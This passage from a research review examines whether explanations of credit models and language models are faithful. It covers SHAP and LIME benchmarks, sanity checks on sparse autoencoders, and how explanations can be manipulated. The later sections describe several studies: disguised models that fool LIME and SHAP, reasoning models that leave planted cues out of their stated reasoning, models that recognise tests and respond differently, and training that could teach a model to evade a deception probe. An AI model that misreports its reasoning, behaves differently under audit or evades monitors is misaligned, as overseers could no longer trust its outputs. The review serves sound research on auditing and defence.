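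In six of the seven rule systems, when a denial had several independent reasons, naming just one almost never showed the person how to get approved. Twenty language models wrote explanations for the benchmark, and 17,859 of these explanations gave at least one true reason in full. Of those, 37% did not mention enough for the person to get a different decision. The five frontier models mentioned enough in 92% to 99% of cases with multiple reasons, but their average fell to 84% when there were four or more reasons.

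The benchmark results also depend on which random choice the models are compared with. All 20 models did better than a random choice of the same number of facts from the case, but the 11 smallest did worse than a random choice from the facts that were actual reasons. Those 11 could identify which facts counted but tended to choose a poor combination of them.

In fair lending, too, identifying a cause did not always lead to a good remedy. In a 2022 workshop paper from the same project, Blattner and Spiess report on two proposals to drop the variables that tools had identified as the main drivers of disparities between groups. Dropping them did not make the models significantly fairer and made them much less accurate. Automated searches for fairer models worked better because they could adjust many variables together.

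### A good average and a worst case

The study has important limits. It had no known correct answer to check the tools against, so it could rank them against each other and against benchmarks but could not show that any tool had found the true main reasons. The bureau required the researchers to hide some variable names, which kept the companies from using their knowledge of credit and prevented any test of the final reason codes. The models had also gone through much less testing and revision than a lender's models would.

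The benchmarks relied partly on SHAP, because the researchers used SHAP values to decide which direction was favourable for the random and correlated variables. If SHAP got the direction wrong for some of them, the researchers would have moved those variables the wrong way, making the benchmarks easier to beat.

Signed SHAP's success is consistent with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that such attributions cannot guarantee better answers than guessing about the effect of a change. Such a guarantee would have to hold for every model in a very flexible class, so a single model that behaves strangely is enough to break it. Blattner and Spiess tested a few models trained on real credit data, in which more late payments usually do mean more risk. A method can work on most models of this kind and still fail on others.

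The averages also hide individual failures. If improving the four drivers lowered the risk by 7 points for 70% of applicants and raised it by 3 points for the other 30%, the average risk would still fall by 4 points. The results therefore support choosing signed SHAP over the other tools in the study for models like these, but a lender would still have to check whether the explanation for a particular applicant is right.

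### Planting the right answer

When no correct answer is available, researchers can create artificial data from a rule they know. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), named after the explanation method it proposes, used such data sets with 5,000 rows and 20 input variables, and repeated each test with four random seeds. LIME and SHAP scored about equally when the rule was linear, and SHAP did better when it was nonlinear. This roughly matches the pattern in the credit study.

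However, planting a rule does not determine the correct attribution. For the nonlinear rules, the benchmark defined it as each variable's value multiplied by the rule's slope at that point. This favours slope-based methods, including the one the paper proposes, over SHAP, which measures something different. The slopes also came from the planted rule rather than the trained model, so a faithful explanation of the model would score lower if the model had learned something slightly different. Arunkumar V's benchmark avoids this problem because the rules themselves make the decisions.

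*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that many earlier benchmarks for tabular data give one correct ranking of variables for the whole data set, which is not suitable for judging an explanation of a single case. It proposes estimating each variable's contribution case by case instead.

### When a language model writes the explanation

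An applicant can't do much with a list of SHAP values, so some developers have a language model turn them into sentences. The language model can turn a correct reason into a false one in the process. Asking it to work out the reasons by itself is worse. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that language models' explanations of credit models generally agreed poorly with feature rankings based on the credit models, unless the researchers supplied those rankings.

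In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (August 2026), Pratama and Tseng audited explanations that a language model wrote from a list of a loan model's main drivers. The loan model combined four boosted ensembles and a neural network, trained on a public data set of 32,581 applications. They averaged SHAP and LIME scores and gave the top four drivers, with the direction of each, to Phi-2, a small language model from 2023. They then checked whether the text named only drivers from the list, got their directions right, and mentioned the most important one.

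The audit covered one applicant, a 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The loan model predicted a 94% chance of default.

| Variable | Attribution | What the text claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | +0.118 | Raises risk |
| Venture loan | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

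The text read well, but it got the direction wrong for three of the four variables it named, left out the most important one, and added age, which was not on the list of four. Pratama and Tseng stress that one case cannot give a failure rate. They recommend running the three checks on every explanation and using a fixed template when any check fails.

The attributions behind the text were also unreliable. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten variables but ranked them differently, and LIME's top variable was 11th in SHAP's ranking. Averaging two such rankings can produce a list that neither method supports.

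In a larger test from November 2026, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens had five language models explain why 100 applicants from the German Credit data were rejected, using each applicant's three largest SHAP values. The share of variables given the right direction varied widely.

| Language model | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% |
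| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% |

Most of the mistakes sounded reasonable. In this data, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described it that way. It also tended to name the checking account as the leading reason regardless of the SHAP values. The checking account was less often the true leading reason for women, so GPT-4o mini got the leading reason right for 65% of women and 90% of men. Interpretability researchers could run into the same problem when they use a language model to label learned features, since it may produce the label that sounds most likely rather than the one that fits the evidence.

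Across this and three other data sets, 86% of the errors in direction came from presenting a favourable variable as a reason for the rejection. Van den Bulck and colleagues ranked the SHAP values by absolute size, so the list already included favourable variables. Pratama and Tseng did the same, and their list included the applicant's income and the venture loan. Ranking by signed value would have kept favourable variables off the list and might have prevented many of the errors.

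Both studies compared the text with the SHAP attributions, not with the loan model, so a language model that accurately repeats a wrong attribution would pass every check.

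## Control experiments on language models: whether explanations reflect the computation

Blattner and Spiess had no correct answers to check their loan-model tools against, so they checked whether the tools beat randomly chosen variables. Researchers who study language models have the same problem and can directly use the same kind of comparison. They can also change the steps between a model's input and its output, which validators of loan models rarely do.

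### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this experiment and argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

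In an early example from 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the network's weights, so a map that outlines a bird can look convincing even if the network hasn't learned what a bird is.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on normal Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. As another control, they fed the normal models fresh random numbers in place of each token, so a repeated word got different numbers each time.

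A language model then labelled 100 learned features from each autoencoder. Each label's score measured how well the language model could use it to recognise the tokens that activated the feature. For the largest model tested, the scores for normal and random networks overlapped, while the scores with random tokens were close to chance. The gap between normal and random networks was wider for the smaller models.

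One possible reason is that text has structure before any network processes it. Even a random network treats the word "bank" fairly consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "bank" and a labeller can name it correctly. Heap and colleagues did find one difference: in later layers, the autoencoder's features responded to a wider range of tokens in trained models, while in random ones they still responded to only one or a few. A feature for a single word is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything, but a feature for dangerous requests in any wording would be much harder to find in a random network.

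The autoencoders may have described the random networks correctly. Similarly, if a lender shuffled its default records and trained a boosted ensemble on them, SHAP would still return a ranked list of variables for every applicant, and that list might accurately describe a useless model. A validator can run this control by training one extra model, then check whether colleagues can tell its explanations from the real model's.

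### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activity built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones, which is a problem for an auditor looking for something rare.

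They then trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions that had random parts.

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one learned feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test is an intervention. For example, researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

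These results look worse for sparse autoencoders than they are. The rebuilding score of 0.79 came from a version whose directions started out random but could move as long as their similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. That leaves a lot of room for learning, because such a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in the activity of the main model tested typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With the random directions completely fixed, the score fell to 0.58 for rebuilding and to between 0.57 and 0.62 for changing facts.

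Even so, a score of about 0.6 with random directions means a successful intervention is weaker evidence than it seems. The test trains a filter to choose which learned features to change, and with 73,728 to choose from, it can often find a combination that works. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the usual tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They did not test transcoders.

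### From a warning to a statistical test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of error. Each has a familiar counterpart in credit models or small networks.

| Kind of error | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | LIME selects different variables when rerun | Repeat runs and correct for multiple comparisons |
| Misspecification | A straight line cannot describe a step at 80% utilisation | Report how badly the best explanation fits |
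| Non-identifiability | Thousands of accounts fit one small network | Use more informative interventions or allow fewer kinds of explanation |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe finds applicants' ages in a loan model that ignores age | Compare with a suitable random network |

To test an explanation, a researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the original. If that number is k, the p-value is:

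p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies matches the original, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The random copies need no training, so the test is feasible even for large models.

The test changed the conclusions of some standard experiments. One used probes to detect whether film reviews were positive from the activity of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT at any layer. Probes that identified parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

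Another experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's representations of their names. A probe on the initial representations, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation. A probe still explained about 38% after the representations had passed through random layers. Probes on the trained layers did better than those on the random layers, clearly so by the end of the model, but most of the apparent map inside the network was already present in the words.

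Researchers can also randomise what they are trying to predict. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted human ratings of words from a language model's representations of them. The correlation was 0.74 with the real ratings and 0.30 with shuffled ones. Some of the apparent success therefore came from the structure of the data, though 0.30 is far below 0.74. In a more damaging control on another data set, they replaced the correct categories of things with random ones, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

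Beating random networks is a minimal requirement, as the Dead Salmons paper acknowledges. Meeting it shows that an explanation depends on something the network learned, but not that the explanation is the right one.

### Changing a step and predicting the result

Circuit tracing produces graphs that describe a replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs on the original model. They typically reversed the strength of a group of learned features, ran the later layers, and checked whether other features and the answer changed as the graph predicted.

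For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The first digit stayed the same, which supports the idea of separate paths. The last digit changed to 8, as it would if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment therefore supported the broad account of two paths but not the more detailed explanation of how the last digit changes.

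In a more general test, the researchers compared one learned feature's influence on another, according to the graph, with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures put the effects in the same order. The graph also predicted effects on the model's output better than two simpler measures, a feature's strength and its direct connection to the output.

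One layer after a change, the replacement and original models had shifted in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8), but errors then built up from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders reproduced the original activity more accurately, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and considerably worse at predicting their size.

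The checks on individual graphs were also fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect. They held the attention patterns fixed, so they did not test whether these changes would alter which tokens the model attended to.

This is still a stronger kind of test than validators of loan models usually run, because it can check a claim about an intermediate step. Boosted ensembles have fewer such steps to test, because each tree takes the applicant's data directly as input and the software adds up the trees' outputs.

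### An accurate copy that works differently

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output accurately and still compute it in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen in a very small network that computes absolute values, turning −3 into 3, for example. The network needs two units for each input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. A transcoder trained on random inputs easily found these two units.

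Olah then made one input unusually common. It had a 1 in each of the first three positions and a 0 everywhere else, and it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this input as a whole and produced the right output for it. The original network had no such feature and processed the input like any other.

This happened because a penalty keeps the number of active features small, and memorising the repeated input takes one active feature instead of the usual three.

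Suppose the memorised feature adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result to the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If we raise the first input to 1.1 and no other feature becomes active, it gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), while the original network gives (1.1, 1, 1). A graph based on this transcoder would show the first output depending on all three inputs, although in the original network it depends only on the first.

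Olah argues that such differences are limited because a transcoder has to reproduce the model's activity one layer at a time. He compares this to two programs that sort a list. They can use different methods, but if their memory has to match after every step, they are probably using the same one. The toy model shows that a transcoder can still go wrong within a single layer.

His proposed remedy is to make the transcoder match the layer's slopes as well as its outputs, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

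‖J(layer) − J(transcoder)‖²

The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the repeated input, the original network's table has a 1 where an output is paired with its own input and a 0 where it is paired with another of the three. The memorised feature in the invented example would put a 1 in all nine places. The penalty is larger when the tables differ in this way.

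The same idea would let us tell the formulas 2x and x² apart without trying another value of x. Both give 4 when x is 2, but their slopes at that point are 2 and 4.

Comparing full tables would take too much computation for a real model, so Olah compares their effects on random vectors, which gives the same result on average. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. He calls the work very preliminary and warns that a transcoder might satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. He also notes that real models spread each concept over many neurons, so some of their slopes are side effects that a transcoder should not copy.

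A lender could use the same remedy for a surrogate that imitates a neural network. It would not work for boosted trees, because their slopes are zero almost everywhere. For those models, a validator could instead compare how the surrogate and the original respond to realistic changes, such as a 10-point fall in utilisation.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more computation than training a linear probe, so it should offer something a probe does not. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two at detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on new data sets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals. The tests also included harmless requests involving harmful-looking text, such as counting its words.

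| Method | Training data | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activity | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One learned feature | Poor | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 learned features | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activity, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. But the learned features helped the team notice irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. After this and other negative results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but still considered them useful for exploring data.

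Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not test whether the learned features were correct. He argued that even a perfect description of the model's activity might not help a classifier handle new prompts. Members of the DeepMind team replied that a good set of concepts should at least have come close to the probe's performance, and that they had changed priorities because of several failures, including this one. The comparison also did not test whether a sparse autoencoder could find a concept that nobody had thought to label.

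Other comparisons gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that autoencoders sometimes won on individual data sets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find misleading patterns in the data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than the same team's earlier ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated the comparison on eight text-classification tasks, and the two methods tied at 92.21. A different way of computing sparse features did better than both.

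Comparisons with simpler methods have to be fair. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that part of the autoencoders' apparent advantage over ordinary probes in one comparison came from combining information across all the tokens in a text. The advantage shrank when the probes could do the same. Lenders should be equally careful when they choose a benchmark for SHAP, since random variables are easy to beat.

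### Predicting what a model will do

An explanation should also help people predict how a model will respond to a different prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), using odd behaviour they found in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly, and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies.

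They turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions first from the conversation alone, and then with a tool that read the model's internal activity.

None of the three tools improved the answers that GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about either of the two models under study. The tools were sparse autoencoders, natural-language autoencoders, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. They usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause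 in only 0.6% of cases.

The test excluded interventions, because changing the model's activity would come close to running the experiment whose result Claude was supposed to predict. The test therefore provides little evidence about circuit tracing. The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find unusual behaviour that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, perhaps because such behaviour leaves more obvious traces. But a capable reader who sees only the conversation is hard to outperform at predicting ordinary behaviour.

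### Reasons that the model writes itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like an explanation that can be read without special tools. To test whether it is accurate, researchers add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches to B, the cue affected its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

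*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier work, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such cues as little as 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 as little as 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of cue. Keywords related to the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Training type and model family predicted the results better than model size did.

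*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, examines this gap between the reasoning and the answer. The gap matters to anyone who sees only the answer, as an applicant sees only the notice. But a keyword search is a rough measure of acknowledgement. A model might write "the professor says B, but I will work it out myself" and then follow the professor anyway, and the search would count this as an acknowledgement even though the stated reason is false. The answers are also usually shorter than the reasoning, so they may leave out the cue without any attempt to hide it. The 87.5% and the earlier 25% come from different models and scoring methods, so they do not show that models have become more honest.

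Planted cues are also a narrow test, because researchers know in advance which part of the prompt to look for. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points on planted cues but only 2 on more general questions. They also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so the experiment gave no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own answers.

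A lender could run a similar test on its notices by adding a recent late payment to the files of approved applicants and checking whether the notices for those who are now rejected mention late payments. Some omissions would be legitimate, because a small change can cause a borderline applicant to be rejected without being one of the main reasons. The test is more informative when the added problem is serious, such as a bankruptcy, and the file is otherwise strong.

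## Experiments with deceptive models: whether explanations can be manipulated

The misleading explanations described so far were accidental, but a lender might also want one, for example to hide that its model discriminates. To test whether this is possible, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that decided entirely by race or gender and tried to get harmless-looking explanations for them.

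### Models that decided by race or gender

The experiments used German Credit and two criminal justice data sets. COMPAS contains records of defendants in Florida and scores for their risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime describes communities in the United States. The COMPAS model rated every African-American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk. The crime model based its predictions on the white share of a community's population, and the credit model used the applicant's gender.

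LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race or gender as the most important variable in the plain versions of these models. The researchers then disguised the models so that the explanations would point to one or two harmless variables, such as loan repayments relative to income. They tested the disguise on the 10% of each data set they had held back.

| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
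|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the data set | 6,172 defendants | 1,994 communities | 1,000 applicants |
| Protected attribute still first, LIME | 0% | 0% | At most 9% |
| Protected attribute still first, SHAP | 16% | 0% | 15% |
| The same, with two harmless variables | 33% | 29% | Not tested |
| Decisions that matched the plain model, SHAP version | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The disguise worked almost perfectly against LIME. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the 0.42 moved to an unrelated variable. The disguise worked less well against SHAP. With two harmless variables as cover, race still ranked first for about a third of the defendants, so a validator who read 30 explanations would probably have seen it first in about ten. Slack and colleagues think this is because SHAP values have to add up to the prediction, which tends to spread the attribution over several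 variables.

The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the undisguised models in every held-out case, but those built to fool SHAP departed from their own discriminatory rule in 9% to 25% of cases. The paper's introduction therefore overstates the results for SHAP when it suggests that neither method flagged the protected attribute for anyone.

These models prove that a harmless explanation can accompany a thoroughly discriminatory model. They are not evidence that any lender has done this.

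### Why the explanations went wrong

Many of the altered files that LIME and SHAP run through a model describe people who could not exist. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a large house with the low price of a small one. The model's output for such a file never affects a real decision, so the explanation may describe how the model treats artificial cases while the model treats real applicants quite differently.

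Their paper's title refers to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly in tests but polluted on the road. As with the two credit-bureau flags, models that agree on every real applicant can still get different attributions. Even an honest lender has to decide which attribution is more useful, and a dishonest one can exploit the difference.

### Hiding a variable through the comparison data

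A company can also get a flattering explanation without changing the model. Suppose a model adds 6 percentage points of risk for anyone under 25, whatever else is in the file, and the applicant is 23. If a tenth of the people in the comparison data are under 25, age gets an attribution of 5.4 points. If the company compares the applicant only with other people under 25, the attribution falls to zero. Both figures are correct, but the second would be useless to someone who suspected age discrimination.

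A real auditor would notice a comparison group that contained only young people. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, studied whether a company could bias its data less obviously. In their scenario, an auditor finds that a model favours one group, and the company replies that legitimate variables explain the gap. The auditor uses SHAP to divide the gap among the variables, but the company provides only samples of the records, for privacy reasons.

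The researchers ran 46 trials on four data sets, with samples of 200 records. By choosing which records to hand over, the company reduced the attribution to the protected variable by a median of about 90% on two data sets and about 50% on the other two. The auditor compared the model's outputs for the samples with its outputs for the full data, but consistently failed to detect the selection. However, the company knew which tests it had to pass, and the auditor could not compare the other variables. An auditor with the full records might have done better.

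Even routine data preparation can have this effect. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports two explanations of a model's prediction of one person's income. When the researchers grouped ages into ranges for the second explanation, age fell from first to fifth in importance, although the model had not changed. In another test, putting Black and white people in a single category brought the apparent importance of race close to zero. Analysts routinely group values like this for innocent reasons, so the researchers recommend that audits also cover how a company prepared its data.

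Whoever provides a counterfactual explanation can also choose which one to give. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant in the German Credit dataset. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), someone with several to choose from can often pick one that leaves out a sensitive attribute.

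### Better queries and better checks

One defence is to run the model only on realistic applicants. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the artificial files with ones from generators that had learned how the variables in the training data are related. They gave the deceptive models the same generators, which made it a harder test of the defence.

With two of the three generators, LIME detected the protected attribute considerably more often on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many of that data set's 100 variables are population shares that must add up to the whole, a rule the generators probably failed to learn. With the new generators, SHAP was easier to fool than LIME, whereas Slack and colleagues had found the reverse for the original versions. The realistic files also considerably changed LIME's explanations of honest models, so a lender that switched to them would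 have to revalidate its explanations.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AXE, a check that uses no artificial files. AXE takes the variable that an explanation ranks first, finds the real people closest to the applicant on that variable, and predicts the model's decision about the applicant from its decisions about them. If a model decides by gender, its decisions about other women will predict its decision about a woman, but its decisions about people with similar repayments will predict it poorly.

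On German Credit, with a model built to fool LIME, explanations that named gender scored 1.00 and those that named the harmless variable scored 0.68. AXE scored the true explanation higher in all ten tests with models like those Slack and colleagues built. Two established checks got half of their comparisons wrong. They measure how the prediction changes when someone alters a variable, so they also depend on artificial files. A follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), reports the same success for AXE.

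These were easy cases, because a single variable determined the decision. AXE also measures whether a variable predicts the decision, not whether the model uses it. If two credit-bureau flags always agree and the model uses only one, an explanation that named the other would still get a perfect score.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, propose multiplying each variable's LIME value by its SHAP value. On COMPAS, the only data set they used, the product detected the bias more reliably than either method alone. But the models they tested it against were designed to fool LIME or SHAP, not the combination, and they acknowledge this limitation. Multiplication is also a concern because if a deceptive model pushes the LIME value for race to zero, the product is zero whatever the SHAP value is.

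### Giving the auditor control

Bordt and colleagues argue for a different kind of defence, in which the examiner chooses the comparison data. This would have stopped the company in Laberge and colleagues' scenario, because its method depended on selecting the records itself.

Access to the code and training data also helps. An auditor who reads the code may find a built-in disguise, and one with the training data can generate more realistic queries. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. But full access does not let an auditor determine which explanation is right. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet even when they made the same prediction for the same patient, SHAP could explain it quite differently depending on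 the model. An auditor would struggle to argue that the company should have chosen the other model.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. For the COMPAS model built to fool LIME, counting decisions by group would have been enough to reveal the bias. The model rated 100% of African-American defendants and 0% of the others as high risk, and the method used to fool LIME did not change those ratings.

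Tests of outcomes also have weaknesses. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can manipulate the audit data to pass them, so the auditor has to control that data too. A gap in outcomes between groups also does not show what caused it. This has mattered more in US lending since July 2026, when Regulation B lost its test for neutral policies with discriminatory effects. A regulator may now need to know whether the model used the protected attribute, and a manipulated explanation is wrong about that.

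Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) find explanations more useful in *Unpacking the Black Box*. They simulated a lender and a regulator with different aims, using credit-bureau data on more than 200,000 borrowers. The unrestricted lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. When the regulator constrained the model with a general-purpose explanation, the gap fell to 0.9 points. An explanation focused on the variables most related to group differences reduced the gap to nearly zero.

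This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the simulated lender could exploit anything the explanation left out but could not choose or tamper with the explanation itself. The results therefore support explanations that a regulator designs for a specific concern, but provide little evidence about those that a lender supplies.

Nobody has found a complete defence. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* concludes from earlier work that detection methods cannot, in general, rule out manipulation.

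### Who has a reason to mislead

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial uses of explanations. A developer looking for a bug wants an accurate explanation, while a bank that has rejected an applicant may prefer one that the applicant cannot contest. Validators fall between the two, since they look for flaws in a model their employer wants to use.

The models in these experiments produced misleading LIME and SHAP explanations only because researchers designed them to. An ordinary boosted ensemble learns from repayment records, and its SHAP values play no part in its training. They can still influence which model a lender chooses. If a lender trains 100 equally accurate models and keeps the one with the most respectable SHAP plot, that plot may make the model look better than it is, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone.

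A language model's developer may have the same motive as the lender, because a reassuring explanation makes the model easier to release. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a developer who knows an auditor's tests can change the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying flaw. They also note that Google, while lobbying the EU over the AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code.

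A language model can behave in ways that cause problems its developer never intended. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 openly available models could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance, and that presenting a request as a test changed how some of them responded. The models were small or mid-sized. Such a change makes test results a poor guide to ordinary use, even though it does not establish that a model intends to hide anything.

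Training may create a similar problem. Suppose a developer uses a probe to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity and trains the model until the probe finds none. The model may have stopped deceiving, or it may now represent deception in a way that the probe misses, and the training rewards both outcomes equally. This pressure would apply to a loan model only if its lender made clean explanations part of the training.

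### What an auditor of language models can borrow

The weakness that Slack and colleagues found applies directly to Shapley values for tokens, because deleting words produces text that hardly anyone would write. It applies less to methods that read a model's internal activity during a real conversation, since they do not need artificial prompts. Methods that change this activity are more vulnerable than those that only read it, because they can push it into states that ordinary text would never produce.

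The rule that the auditor should control the queries carries over well to language models. The auditor should choose the prompts, keep them from the developer until the test, and draw as many as possible from real use. Casper and colleagues would also give auditors access to the model's weights and internal activity, its training data, and the developer's test results. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors work on site, so that the weights never leave the building.

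However, a bank validator's assumption that the model is passive does not carry over to frontier models. A loan file has the same columns in a test as in everyday use, so if a validator reruns last month's applications through the bank's model, the model will score them exactly as it did the first time. A frontier model's prompt can reveal a test through its wording, the preceding instructions, or the available tools. An auditor who copies a user's question but not its full context may get a different answer from the one the user received.

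## Accuracy comparisons: whether interpretable models can replace explained ones

Explanations can be unfaithful, unstable or manipulated because one model makes the decision and a separate method explains it. A lender could avoid this problem by making decisions with a model that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that lenders, courts and hospitals should do this.

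### Why Rudin rejects explanations

Rudin's main argument is that a post hoc explanation can't match the original model perfectly. If it did, the lender could use the explanation to make its decisions instead of the original. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell which. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten.

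An explanation that closely matches a model's predictions may still misrepresent how the model works, because it can make the same predictions from different variables. Rudin's example is the COMPAS reoffending scores. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only variables such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

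The argument is strongest against surrogate models, which try to reproduce the whole model. It is weaker against SHAP, which only divides a prediction among the input features and, for tree models, can do so exactly. But even an exact division can rest on the wrong comparison if the lender has chosen an unsuitable baseline.

Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. She writes that when the data consist of meaningful variables in a table, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her team gained more by reading the models to find errors in the data, then correcting them.

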